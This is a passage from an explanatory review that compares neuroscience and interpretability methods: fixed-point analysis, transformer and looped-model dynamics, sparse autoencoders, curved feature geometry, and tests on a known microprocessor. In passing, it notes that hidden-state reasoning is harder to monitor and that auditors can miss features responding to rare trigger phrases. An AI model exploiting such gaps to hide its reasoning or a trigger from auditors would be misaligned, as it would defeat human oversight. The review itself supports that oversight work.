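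Whether monkeys use this mechanism is less certain. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found two models that fitted the prefrontal recordings equally well. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one model and slightly changed the inputs in the other. The network in *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, trained to reproduce both the recordings and the behaviour, had a grid of fixed points instead of a line. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that a rotation follows the early accumulation of evidence. The fixed-point search gives a reliable account of the trained network, but other networks could solve the same task differently.

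### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the search to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four types of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network. The points lay along a curve aligned with the weights that read out the sentiment. Positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words had little effect.

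In the main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100 tokens. By the end of an average review, which had about 175 words, the slowest mode would retain 84% of the first word's contribution, and the next two would each retain 17%.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also started the network from random states with no input, and its speed fell to almost zero within a few steps. This is evidence of attraction from the running network, but it is weaker than a test that pushes the state off the curve, because they drew the starting states from those the network had visited while processing reviews. At many of these states, the network was already moving slowly.

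The task was also favourable, because a line attractor keeps a running total and simple classifiers that add up a score for each word already do well on sentiment. Word order matters more in phrases such as "not good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied a toy task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor, and separate, faster-decaying modes handled the two modifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports stable fixed points and saddles in recurrent networks that sort sentences into seven intents.

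### Why the search does not transfer directly to transformers

Searching for fixed points requires an update rule that repeats, but a standard transformer applies each layer only once, so an eigenvalue of 0.99 at layer 10 does not indicate a memory. The eigenvalues of single layers also don't determine the combined effect of several layers. Suppose one layer multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the next by the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so repeating either layer would eventually shrink any displacement toward zero. But applying one layer after the other amplifies some displacements about 4.5 times.

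A transformer applies the same rule at every token, but its context keeps growing and so never reaches a fixed point. It also has no equivalent of running with zero input, because it takes a step only when it has another token to process.

### Measurements across layers and tokens

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, and they conclude that the models route information through rotations at every depth. The 98% is not evidence of a learned rotation, because a random n × n matrix with independent Gaussian entries has only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096 that is about 51, so almost 99% of the random matrix's eigenvalues are also in complex pairs.

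Their other main result has a better control, an untrained copy of OLMo. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to find how a small change at the first layer affects the last, and measured the product's effective rank, which is low when a few directions dominate. The effective rank fell from about 326 in the untrained model to about 42 after training, and in Llama it was 6.7. Training therefore concentrates the model's sensitivity in a few directions. But their conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive does not follow, because a map can have a low effective rank without losing any direction. For example, a map that amplifies one direction 300 times and passes on the other 4,095 at full strength has an effective rank of 1.7.

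The study did not test for an attractor. Fernando and Guitchounts altered the Jacobians and recalculated their product, but did not displace the running model's activations. Their earlier test, which displaced Llama's activations and tracked their recovery, provides more direct evidence on that question.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, treated depth as a noisy flow in two small Pythia models. For each vocabulary token, Quemy averaged the activations at all positions where that token came next, which gave one path through the layers per token. The fitted rule has the form

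z(l+1) = z(l) + a(z(l)) + noise

The function a can differ between layers. With 16 principal components, a quadratic function explained a median of 83% of the variance in the steps of Pythia-160M, compared with 69% for a linear one. Quemy then simulated a flow that was linear at full width, apart from a constant shift, and it reproduced 88% of the quadratic function's advantage. Most of the apparent curvature therefore came from reducing the data to 16 components.

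Only 48% of tokens' steps between layers pointed up the density gradient, compared with 49% when Quemy paired steps with the gradients of other tokens. If layers moved tokens towards dense regions, as in a simple attractor picture, most steps would point up the gradient. The result is therefore evidence against this kind of attractor, but it comes from observed paths rather than from a perturbation.

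Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrowed measures that neuroscientists use to distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia. They combined long-range correlation over time and variability in synchrony into one index, which they computed while GPT-2-medium generated 256 tokens. Reasoning prompts had the highest average index, but after correction for multiple comparisons they differed significantly only from high-temperature sampling. The statistics also look inconsistent, because the standard errors reported for reasoning and repetition imply a t statistic of 7.9, while the paper reports 2.48.

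Ugail and Howard perturbed the model by removing attention heads or adding noise to the weights in its top four layers. They recorded activations only from earlier layers, which the damage could affect only by changing the generated text. The test therefore could not show whether activity returns to an attractor.

An average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps is not evidence against an attractor, because a noisy system with an attractor can produce the same value. If the state follows hₜ₊₁ = 0.2hₜ + ε, where ε is noise, it is strongly drawn to zero, and the correlation between successive steps is −(1 − 0.2)/2 = −0.4. *The Geometry of Thought* finds this value in every domain and at both model sizes, and argues from it that reasoning zigzags instead of flowing towards attractors.

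### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason without writing text, by feeding a hidden state back in as the next input. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training GPT-2 small to do this, CODI and COCONUT. It describes CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an expanding system. Each run has only six hidden states, and the labels are based mainly on two-dimensional plots and the logarithm of the ratio between successive step lengths, which is negative when steps shrink.

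Steps can shrink even when there is no attractor. Suppose a rule adds steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in a fixed direction, regardless of the current state. The logarithm is always negative, but the path never settles, and two paths that start apart stay equally far apart. Duraipandian and colleagues also added noise to the input embeddings and measured the divergence. This tests sensitivity to the question, since a different input can have a different attractor. To test for an attractor, they would have to displace a hidden state partway through without changing the question.

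### Looped models

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. For a given prompt, each pass applies the same update, so a fixed point has the same meaning as in a recurrent network.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. They measured how far each model's state was from its state after the 128th loop. This distance must end at zero even for a drifting model, so the informative result is how early it fell. Each layer in the repeated block settled at its own fixed point. The activity therefore follows a closed cycle when plotted layer by layer, which could be mistaken for a rotation even though the state after each complete loop stays the same.

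In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point, rising to 0.14% with a long system prompt that described a persona. These figures depend on a hand-chosen threshold. The classifier counts a token as reaching a fixed point if 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the last one, so it would also count a small orbit as a fixed point.

Blayney and colleagues explain the convergence partly by input injection, which feeds the prompt's representation into the block again on every loop. Without it, the linear part of the update carries the old state forward with an eigenvalue of 1. In the converted Llama, which has input injection, the linear part's largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.48. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the corresponding value for the full Jacobian is generally larger, so 0.48 alone does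 not establish stability. Blayney and colleagues tested the effect more directly by training small models with the linear part's largest eigenvalue magnitude fixed at values from 0.25 to 1. At 1, the activations kept growing and predictions worsened beyond the trained number of loops, while the stable models kept their performance.

Training also affects whether fixed points form. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained models with five loops and then tested them in two ways. In the first test, they ran the models for 64 loops. In the second, each loop processing a new token read only the earlier tokens' final states, instead of their states from the same loop as usual.

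| Gradients computed through | Rise in perplexity with 64 loops | Rise with final states only |
|---|---|---|
| All five loops | Over 25% | 21% |
| The last two loops | At most 2% | At most 3% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The second test perturbs the running model by replacing the context that the new token's state depends on. The predictions barely depend on the path the earlier tokens' states took, as expected if the states settle at fixed points. The test doesn't displace a settled state to see whether it returns.

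Even an exact fixed point may not be an attractor. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) shows that a looped transformer can oscillate around one. With an eigenvalue of −1.1, for example, each loop overshoots the fixed point by more than the last. If the model moves only halfway to the new state each time, the eigenvalue becomes 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 and the oscillation dies out, but the fixed point doesn't move. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that refine a state until it barely changes, but a state can meet that criterion even if nearby states don't return to it.

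*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) comes closer to a full attractor analysis, but for an image classifier, the Continuous Thought Machine. It combines the full Jacobian at the fixed point with repeated iteration, which converged in 99.4% of cases, and reports no second basin of attraction. The same analysis should be feasible for a looped language model. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that the influence of the starting state shrinks exponentially if all eigenvalues at the fixed point are below 1 in magnitude. Huginn already starts from a random state, so a researcher could run one prompt from many starting states, displace some of them after they settle, and check whether they all reach the same final state.

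*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets a stable fixed point as the completion of reasoning. But convergence only means that further loops will not change the state, and a model can settle on a wrong answer. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving reasoning from text into hidden states makes it harder to interpret and control. With no written reasoning to read, an auditor would still have to find out what a settled state represents.

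## Sparse features, mixed selectivity and curved representations

To find out what a settled state represents, an auditor first has to choose units for describing it. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both found that single neurons are often poor units, because many respond to several unrelated things. Many neuroscientists think this mixing is useful to the brain and study how whole population states are arranged, whereas interpretability researchers have mostly tried to undo the mixing and recover a list of separate features.

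### Why mixing can be useful

Suppose two variables, a and b, each take the value 1 or −1. One neuron's rate follows a and another's follows b, so the four conditions form the corners of a square. A linear readout computes w₁a + w₂b + c and responds if the result is positive. This readout cannot compute exclusive-or, which is true when a and b differ. Its values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to 2c, as do its values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the values in one pair can't both be positive while those in the other are both negative.

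Adding a neuron that responds to 2a + b (linear mixed selectivity) does not let the readout separate any more groupings of the four conditions, because the neuron's rate is just another weighted sum. Adding a neuron that responds to the product ab (nonlinear mixed selectivity) lifts two of the corners out of the plane, so the readout can separate all 16 possible groupings, up from 14. The model's correct answer in the four-cell example has the same structure.

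*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Two monkeys had to remember two objects in order for one of two types of memory test, giving 24 conditions in total. The experimenters recorded 237 neurons and added noise to equalise each neuron's average response to the two types of test, so that no neuron was selective for the type of test in the usual sense. A linear decoder using the whole population initially identified the type of test only at chance, but its accuracy rose as the monkeys had more to remember, because the neurons' responses to particular combinations of test and objects still carried information about the type of test.

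The experimenters also estimated how many of the 2²⁴ possible two-way groupings of the conditions a linear readout could make. With enough neurons it could make all of them, which corresponds to 24 dimensions. The largest populations included artificial neurons, made by relabelling the objects in real recordings, so this maximum is partly an extrapolation. Simulated neurons that each responded to one variable gave fewer than eight dimensions. Dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify both objects. This fall disappeared when the experimenters removed the nonlinear part of the responses, but not when they removed the linear part.

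Not every neuron mixes variables. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that responded only to number or only to the decision, as well as neurons that mixed variables.

### Superposition

Neurons in language models also respond to mixtures, but the usual explanation is nearly the opposite. The monkeys' neurons spread three variables over many dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model squeezes many features into few dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state it as

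h = Σ fᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most inputs. There are many more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they are nearly so.

High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. A standard bound guarantees space for about 28,000 directions if every pair must have a cosine below 0.1, and for more than 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2. But features that share the space this way interfere with each other. If the model reads a feature by projecting onto its direction, 50 other active features of strength 1 add an error of about √50/64 = 0.11. With 4,096 active features, the error would be as large as the signal, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

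A list of features can also describe nonlinear mixing, but it needs an entry for each combination that matters. The monkeys' 24 conditions could require up to 24 entries, even though only three variables define them.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers can look for the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which uses two linear maps:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

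ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z has many more entries than h, and each entry is the strength of one feature. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other term penalises activity in z. Researchers often keep the columns of W_dec at unit length, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

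The method comes from sparse coding in vision research, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, points out that neurons were the sparse factors that explained an image in that earlier work, whereas in an SAE they are the data that the features explain.

The penalty can also distort the dictionary. Suppose every mention of a dog activates an "animal" direction u and a perpendicular "dog" direction v, each with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (u + v)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. An SAE with a spare entry will therefore tend to learn the combination, even if the model treats the two parts separately. Larger dictionaries have more spare entries, so a feature in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one.

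### Are the features real?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Concepts* that SAE features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons and to fire in more consistent contexts. The features also point to variables that nobody thought to label, which dPCA cannot do. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found this useful for studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line. They first made little progress with probes and interventions alone, because they were probing for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. A dictionary of 10 million features helped them find better quantities to probe for.

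Li and colleagues found that features firing in the same stretch of text also point in similar directions, far more often than in shuffled or random controls. But feature splitting could produce this by itself, because if an SAE divides one concept among several nearly parallel features, those features will probably fire in the same documents.

The harder problem is that the features in the dictionary depend on the SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

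Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, a loose criterion that allows angles of up to about 45°.

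Removing unstable features did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Automatic explanations of the unstable features mentioned a "substring" in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. Ignoring unstable features could still be a mistake, because an auditor might be looking for a feature that responds to a rare trigger phrase, and such a feature would also have little effect on the average prediction.

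Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs divide up the same region of activation space in different ways. The unstable features span roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run is better evidence, because it worked about equally well on another. They also warn, citing earlier work, that SAEs trained on random networks can produce features with plausible explanations too.

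### Circles for days and months

A concept may also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. To find such features, they grouped SAE features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

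A circle in a PCA plot is weak evidence by itself. If the vector for each day of the week is most similar to those for the days before and after it, with Sunday next to Monday, the leading components will be a sine and a cosine. This is the circular version of the waves that PCA finds in smooth data.

Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral correctly answered 31 about days and 125 about months. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to use them for this task.

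They then fitted a probe that converts the activation at the day's token into a point on a circle. They moved the point from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. Averaging the rest removes any other information about the original day from the activation, so the test shows that moving the point is enough to change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

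Two other results support the interpretation that the days form a circle. When Engels and colleagues moved the point to places that no day occupies, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. "Very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday. But they found few other interpretable features of this kind, and do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

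### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a model computes with a curved representation. They took prose and wrapped it at a fixed width between 15 and 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the width from the text and put line breaks in the right places by about the third line. In one example the width is 50, the current line has 42 characters, and the rest of the sentence, " aluminum.", needs ten. The model has to break the line, and it does so in three steps:

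1. Attention heads in the early layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break from the lengths of the tokens.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much space remains.
3. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

The average activations for the 150 character counts trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count along one axis. Ten SAE features each cover part of the curve. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to 45 to 65.

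The curve makes the comparison in step 2 possible. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the count i lies at angle θᵢ on a circle and the width k at θₖ. An attention head can rotate one of them by φ and take the dot product:

cos(θᵢ − θₖ + φ)

The product of the two representations is largest when the count is a certain distance short of the width, so the head responds as the end of the line approaches. If both numbers lay on a single axis, their product would grow with each of them. The model uses several heads with different offsets, which together give a finer estimate than any one head.

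Gurnee and colleagues show that ripples like those in the model appear whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions, so the shape of the curve is less informative than it looks. Their interventions are stronger evidence that the model uses the count to decide where to break lines. When they replaced the count's component in the six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing those dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks.

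*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracked a small model during training and found that the curve emerged as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the same subspace had no effect early in training but did more harm as the curve formed. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* found similar features in open models, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting. A label for one feature describes only a short piece of the curve, which doesn't show the whole curve or how the model uses it.

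### Rings and grids in the brain

Gurnee and colleagues compare the counting features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, and to boundary cells, which fire when it is a certain distance from a wall. The circle of days more closely resembles the code of head-direction cells. Each fires when the animal faces a particular direction, and their combined activity traces a ring.

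Grid cells fire at many regularly spaced locations, so one cell's firing doesn't identify where an animal is, but cells with different spacings can together narrow it down. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a loosely similar code for years in Llama 3.1 8B. Some SAE features depended on a year's last digit, so their firing repeated every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. Grid codes may also extend beyond physical space. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* describes grid-like signals that may encode structure shared between different tasks.

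Two representations can have the same shape but depend on different mechanisms. In the standard account of the head-direction ring, recurrent connections keep the activity at one point on the ring even when no input arrives, so the ring is an attractor. In a transformer, the word "Monday" places the activation on the circle, and no mechanism is needed to keep it there.

### Sparse features as pieces of a curve

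Bhalla and colleagues combine the two pictures by treating an activation as the sum of a few points, each on its own curve or surface. They call these curves and surfaces "manifolds" but note that real representations may not meet the mathematical definition. If every curve is a straight ray, this reduces to the superposition hypothesis above. An SAE could capture a curve compactly, with a small group of features that spans it and is active everywhere along it, or it could tile the curve, with different features for different stretches.

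They tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts whose representations are known to form curves, such as days, colours and temperatures. The SAEs preserved the shape of each curve, but reconstructing it took many more features than the curve has dimensions, and these features were partly redundant. This may explain why steering with single features is often unreliable, since pushing along one local direction moves the activation off the curve.

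Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that tiling could explain why dictionaries differ between runs. Ten features evenly spaced around a circle would reconstruct it equally well after any rotation, so the starting weights would determine their positions. But a flat circle cannot explain the features that failed to reappear in GPT-2, because with four or more evenly spaced features, every feature in one run lies within 45° of a feature in the other and so passes the 0.7 test. For tiling to explain them, the curves or surfaces must occupy more dimensions, such as the six that the character count occupies.

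To regroup features that belong to the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to fire together or exclude one another after accounting for all other features. It grouped the features for colours, days and temperatures well, while cosine similarity, the measure that Engels and colleagues used, did not. That comparison involved only three features per curve. The method also found a group that represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such regrouping a workaround, because the method works poorly when features belong to several curves. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead changes the training for vision models, so that the sparsity penalty applies to which curves are active and not to the position along each one.

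### Generalising across conditions

Neuroscientists can measure whether a population represents a variable in a reusable form without first finding its curve or features. They train a linear decoder on some conditions, test it on conditions left out of training, and average its performance over the possible ways of splitting the conditions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call this measure cross-condition generalisation performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. It is a much harder test than ordinary decoding, which uses new trials from the same conditions.

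The monkeys learned whether to hold or release a button for each of four images. Sometimes the set of rules, called the context, changed for all the images at once, without a signal. Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder could read the current context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation there was at chance. The population distinguished the contexts but had no common direction for them. In the hippocampus, a decoder for context did generalise.

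Generalisation and dimensionality trade off against each other, but a population can be high in both. The square in the exclusive-or example generalises perfectly for a and b. Bending it slightly out of the plane makes exclusive-or decodable and barely affects the generalisation. Bernardi and colleagues found this compromise in all three areas they recorded. Nearly all of the 35 ways to divide the eight conditions into equal halves were decodable, but only a few generalised.

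They also report that generalisation for context fell when monkeys made errors, while ordinary decoding did not fall significantly. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, however, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.069 and 0.063. The drop in decoding was not significant because it was measured less precisely, so the data do not show that generalisation is more closely linked to behaviour than decoding is.

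A variable can have a common direction even when a decoder for it generalises poorly. In the four-cell example, truth moves the activation by (4, 2) under either instruction. A decoder trained only on the truthful cells would use that direction and place its threshold between (3, 3) and (−1, 1). It would classify both cells with the other instruction as false, and so score 50% on them, because the instruction also moves the activation along the truth direction and did not vary in the training data. Jayabahu's probe failed the same kind of test, ranking cases almost perfectly backwards when the listener changed from an ally to a rival.

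Zeng and Wang (2026) turned the monkeys' task into text in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. A model was given one of four nonsense words, answered "left" or "right" and received feedback. When the context changed, a model that had inferred the rule could reverse its answers for all four words after a single mistake. The unmodified Llama and Qwen models did this in only 16% of sessions.

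In those sessions, cross-condition generalisation for context was 0.85, compared with 0.75 in the others. Ordinary decoding differed by nearly as much (0.86 compared with 0.79), so much of the difference may come from a clearer signal rather than a better arrangement. Just before each new word appeared, generalisation was already about 0.90 in the sessions without inference, so a reusable representation of context was not enough for the model to act on it.

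Zeng and Wang also changed the geometry directly by training models to make each variable's direction parallel across conditions, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43%. The training helped much more when applied to the higher layers than to the lower ones. But it used labels for the context, which the model is supposed to infer, so the improvement could come from learning which trials belong together. A useful comparison would use the same labels to make context easier to decode without making its directions parallel.

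## Testing the methods on a microprocessor and other known systems

Researchers who analyse a brain or a language model usually can't check their conclusions, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers understand completely.

### The chip and the right answer

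The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of early home computers such as the Apple I. An earlier project had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run video games, and it gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the start-up.

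In each instruction cycle, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For example, it may send the contents of two registers, which hold one byte each, to an adder and save the result. A successful analysis would discover the registers, the adder and the instruction cycle.

### What each method returned

In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

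| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Each of the 186 transistors belongs to a general-purpose part such as an adder. It seems specific to Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall presumably because only that game's start-up code happened to depend on it. The games are stored in memory outside the chip, and testing a fourth game would probably give a different list of transistors. Lesions in brains and language models are even harder to interpret, because the remaining parts can compensate for the missing one.

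To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting it. They think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. A probe on a language model can mislead in the same way if the activations and the label both change over the course of a text.

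They also looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the number that spiked together was very different from what independent transistors would produce. Recordings from brains show the same combination, which many neuroscientists take as a clue to how neurons interact. But very little coordination is enough to produce it. If every pair among 64 units has a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of their total is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times the variance for independent units. A clock signal that reaches the whole chip could easily cause correlations of that size.

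A local field potential is the summed electrical activity around an electrode. Jonas and Kording imitated it by averaging the switching of nearby transistors. Different regions of the chip had different rhythms, and the power fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some researchers would read such a power law in a brain as a sign of self-organised criticality, a state on the border between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of the computation and are little help in understanding how information flows.

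They next tested these regional signals for Granger causality. Signal A "Granger-causes" signal B if the pasts of A and B together predict B better than B's past alone. They correctly found that the decoder affects the registers and the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But they also found a false link between two independent parts of the decoder, and for Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A false link can appear when two regions respond to the same input with different delays.

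Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method resembles PCA but approximates the data as a product WH of two matrices with no negative entries. They then compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the processor's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

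These matches are probably real, although Jonas and Kording report that they set the number of components to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable result, and that they show the most interpretable of the 150 comparisons. But the clock runs regardless of what the chip is computing, so finding it reveals nothing about the computation.

### Why the methods missed the adder

Apart from the mistakes in the Granger analysis, all these results describe the recordings correctly. The simplest adder shows how correct descriptions can still miss a computation. It takes two bits, a and b, and returns a sum bit and a carry bit. The sum bit is 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is exclusive-or again, and the carry bit is 1 when both inputs are 1.

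If a and b are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5, the sum bit has zero correlation with either input, and a linear regression on both inputs explains none of its variance. The carry bit has a correlation of 0.58 with each input. A researcher relying on correlations would conclude that the inputs affect the carry but not the sum, although they fully determine both.

An experimenter who already suspected that the processor contained an adder could find it by controlling the inputs. In dPCA with a and b as the labels, for example, the variance of the sum bit would be entirely in the interaction term. Jonas and Kording lacked this control because they ran only games, which never isolate one computation. They say that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that it would have helped to know in advance that processors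 contain adders.

Their study therefore tests what they call the "naïve use" of these methods, and a well-designed experiment might have done better. They defend it by saying that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since even a simple task involves attention, several senses and movement. Researchers who study language models have an easier time because they can write prompts that differ in only one respect, but they still can't make the model perform only one computation.

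### Are trained networks easier to understand than chips?

A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, argues that the chip is a misleading comparison for brains and neural networks. Engineers design each level of a computer separately and connect the levels through fixed interfaces, so whoever designs the transistors hardly thinks about the games. There is therefore little reason for a transistor's activity to track anything in a game. Brains and neural networks improve through many small changes, each depending on how well the whole system performs. The essay suggests that this ties their internal states to the outside world.

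As evidence, it cites results from the same methods elsewhere. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to one famous person and have erased specific memories in animals. Interpretability researchers have found features in language models and used them to steer the models' behaviour.

The essay makes the modest claim that researchers can find internal variables that track the world, and can sometimes change behaviour through them, but that nobody can yet explain step by step how a brain or a language model produces a given result. By the weaker standard of finding such variables, the analysis of the chip also partly succeeded, because it found transistors that tracked the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

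The text in a language model's context can determine its task, much as the program in the chip's memory determines which game it runs. A component that seems specific to one task may therefore have a general function.

The essay offers gradual optimisation as a guess and doesn't test it. Other studies make a test possible by applying similar methods to trained networks whose structure the experimenters know.

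### Identifying a network from its activity

Neuroscientists often judge a model of a brain area by how well its activations match recorded neural activity. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this practice by replacing the brain with an artificial network. They used six designs of image-recognition network. Each design served in turn as the target, and all six served as candidate models. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the target. The correct candidate had the same design as the target and, in all but one case, different random starting weights.

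They compared two scores. The first uses linear regression to predict each target unit from a candidate's activations. The second is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the centred activations of the candidate and the target, with one row per image. CKA is stricter than ordinary regression. Suppose the target has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and the candidate has the same two units with one scaled up tenfold. Regression undoes the scaling and gives a perfect score of 1, while CKA gives 0.71.

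Regression ranked the wrong design first for several layers in three of the six targets. In the most worrying case, the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, and regression favored CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who got this result could have concluded that the target has feedback loops. CKA always ranked the correct design first, but some other designs scored almost as high. Its margin grew when Han and colleagues used every unit in the target instead of a sample.

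They then asked a question that sounds easier, whether a target uses convolution or attention. This time they compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 attention-based ones and left out the target's exact design. The scores of the two groups overlapped in almost every layer.

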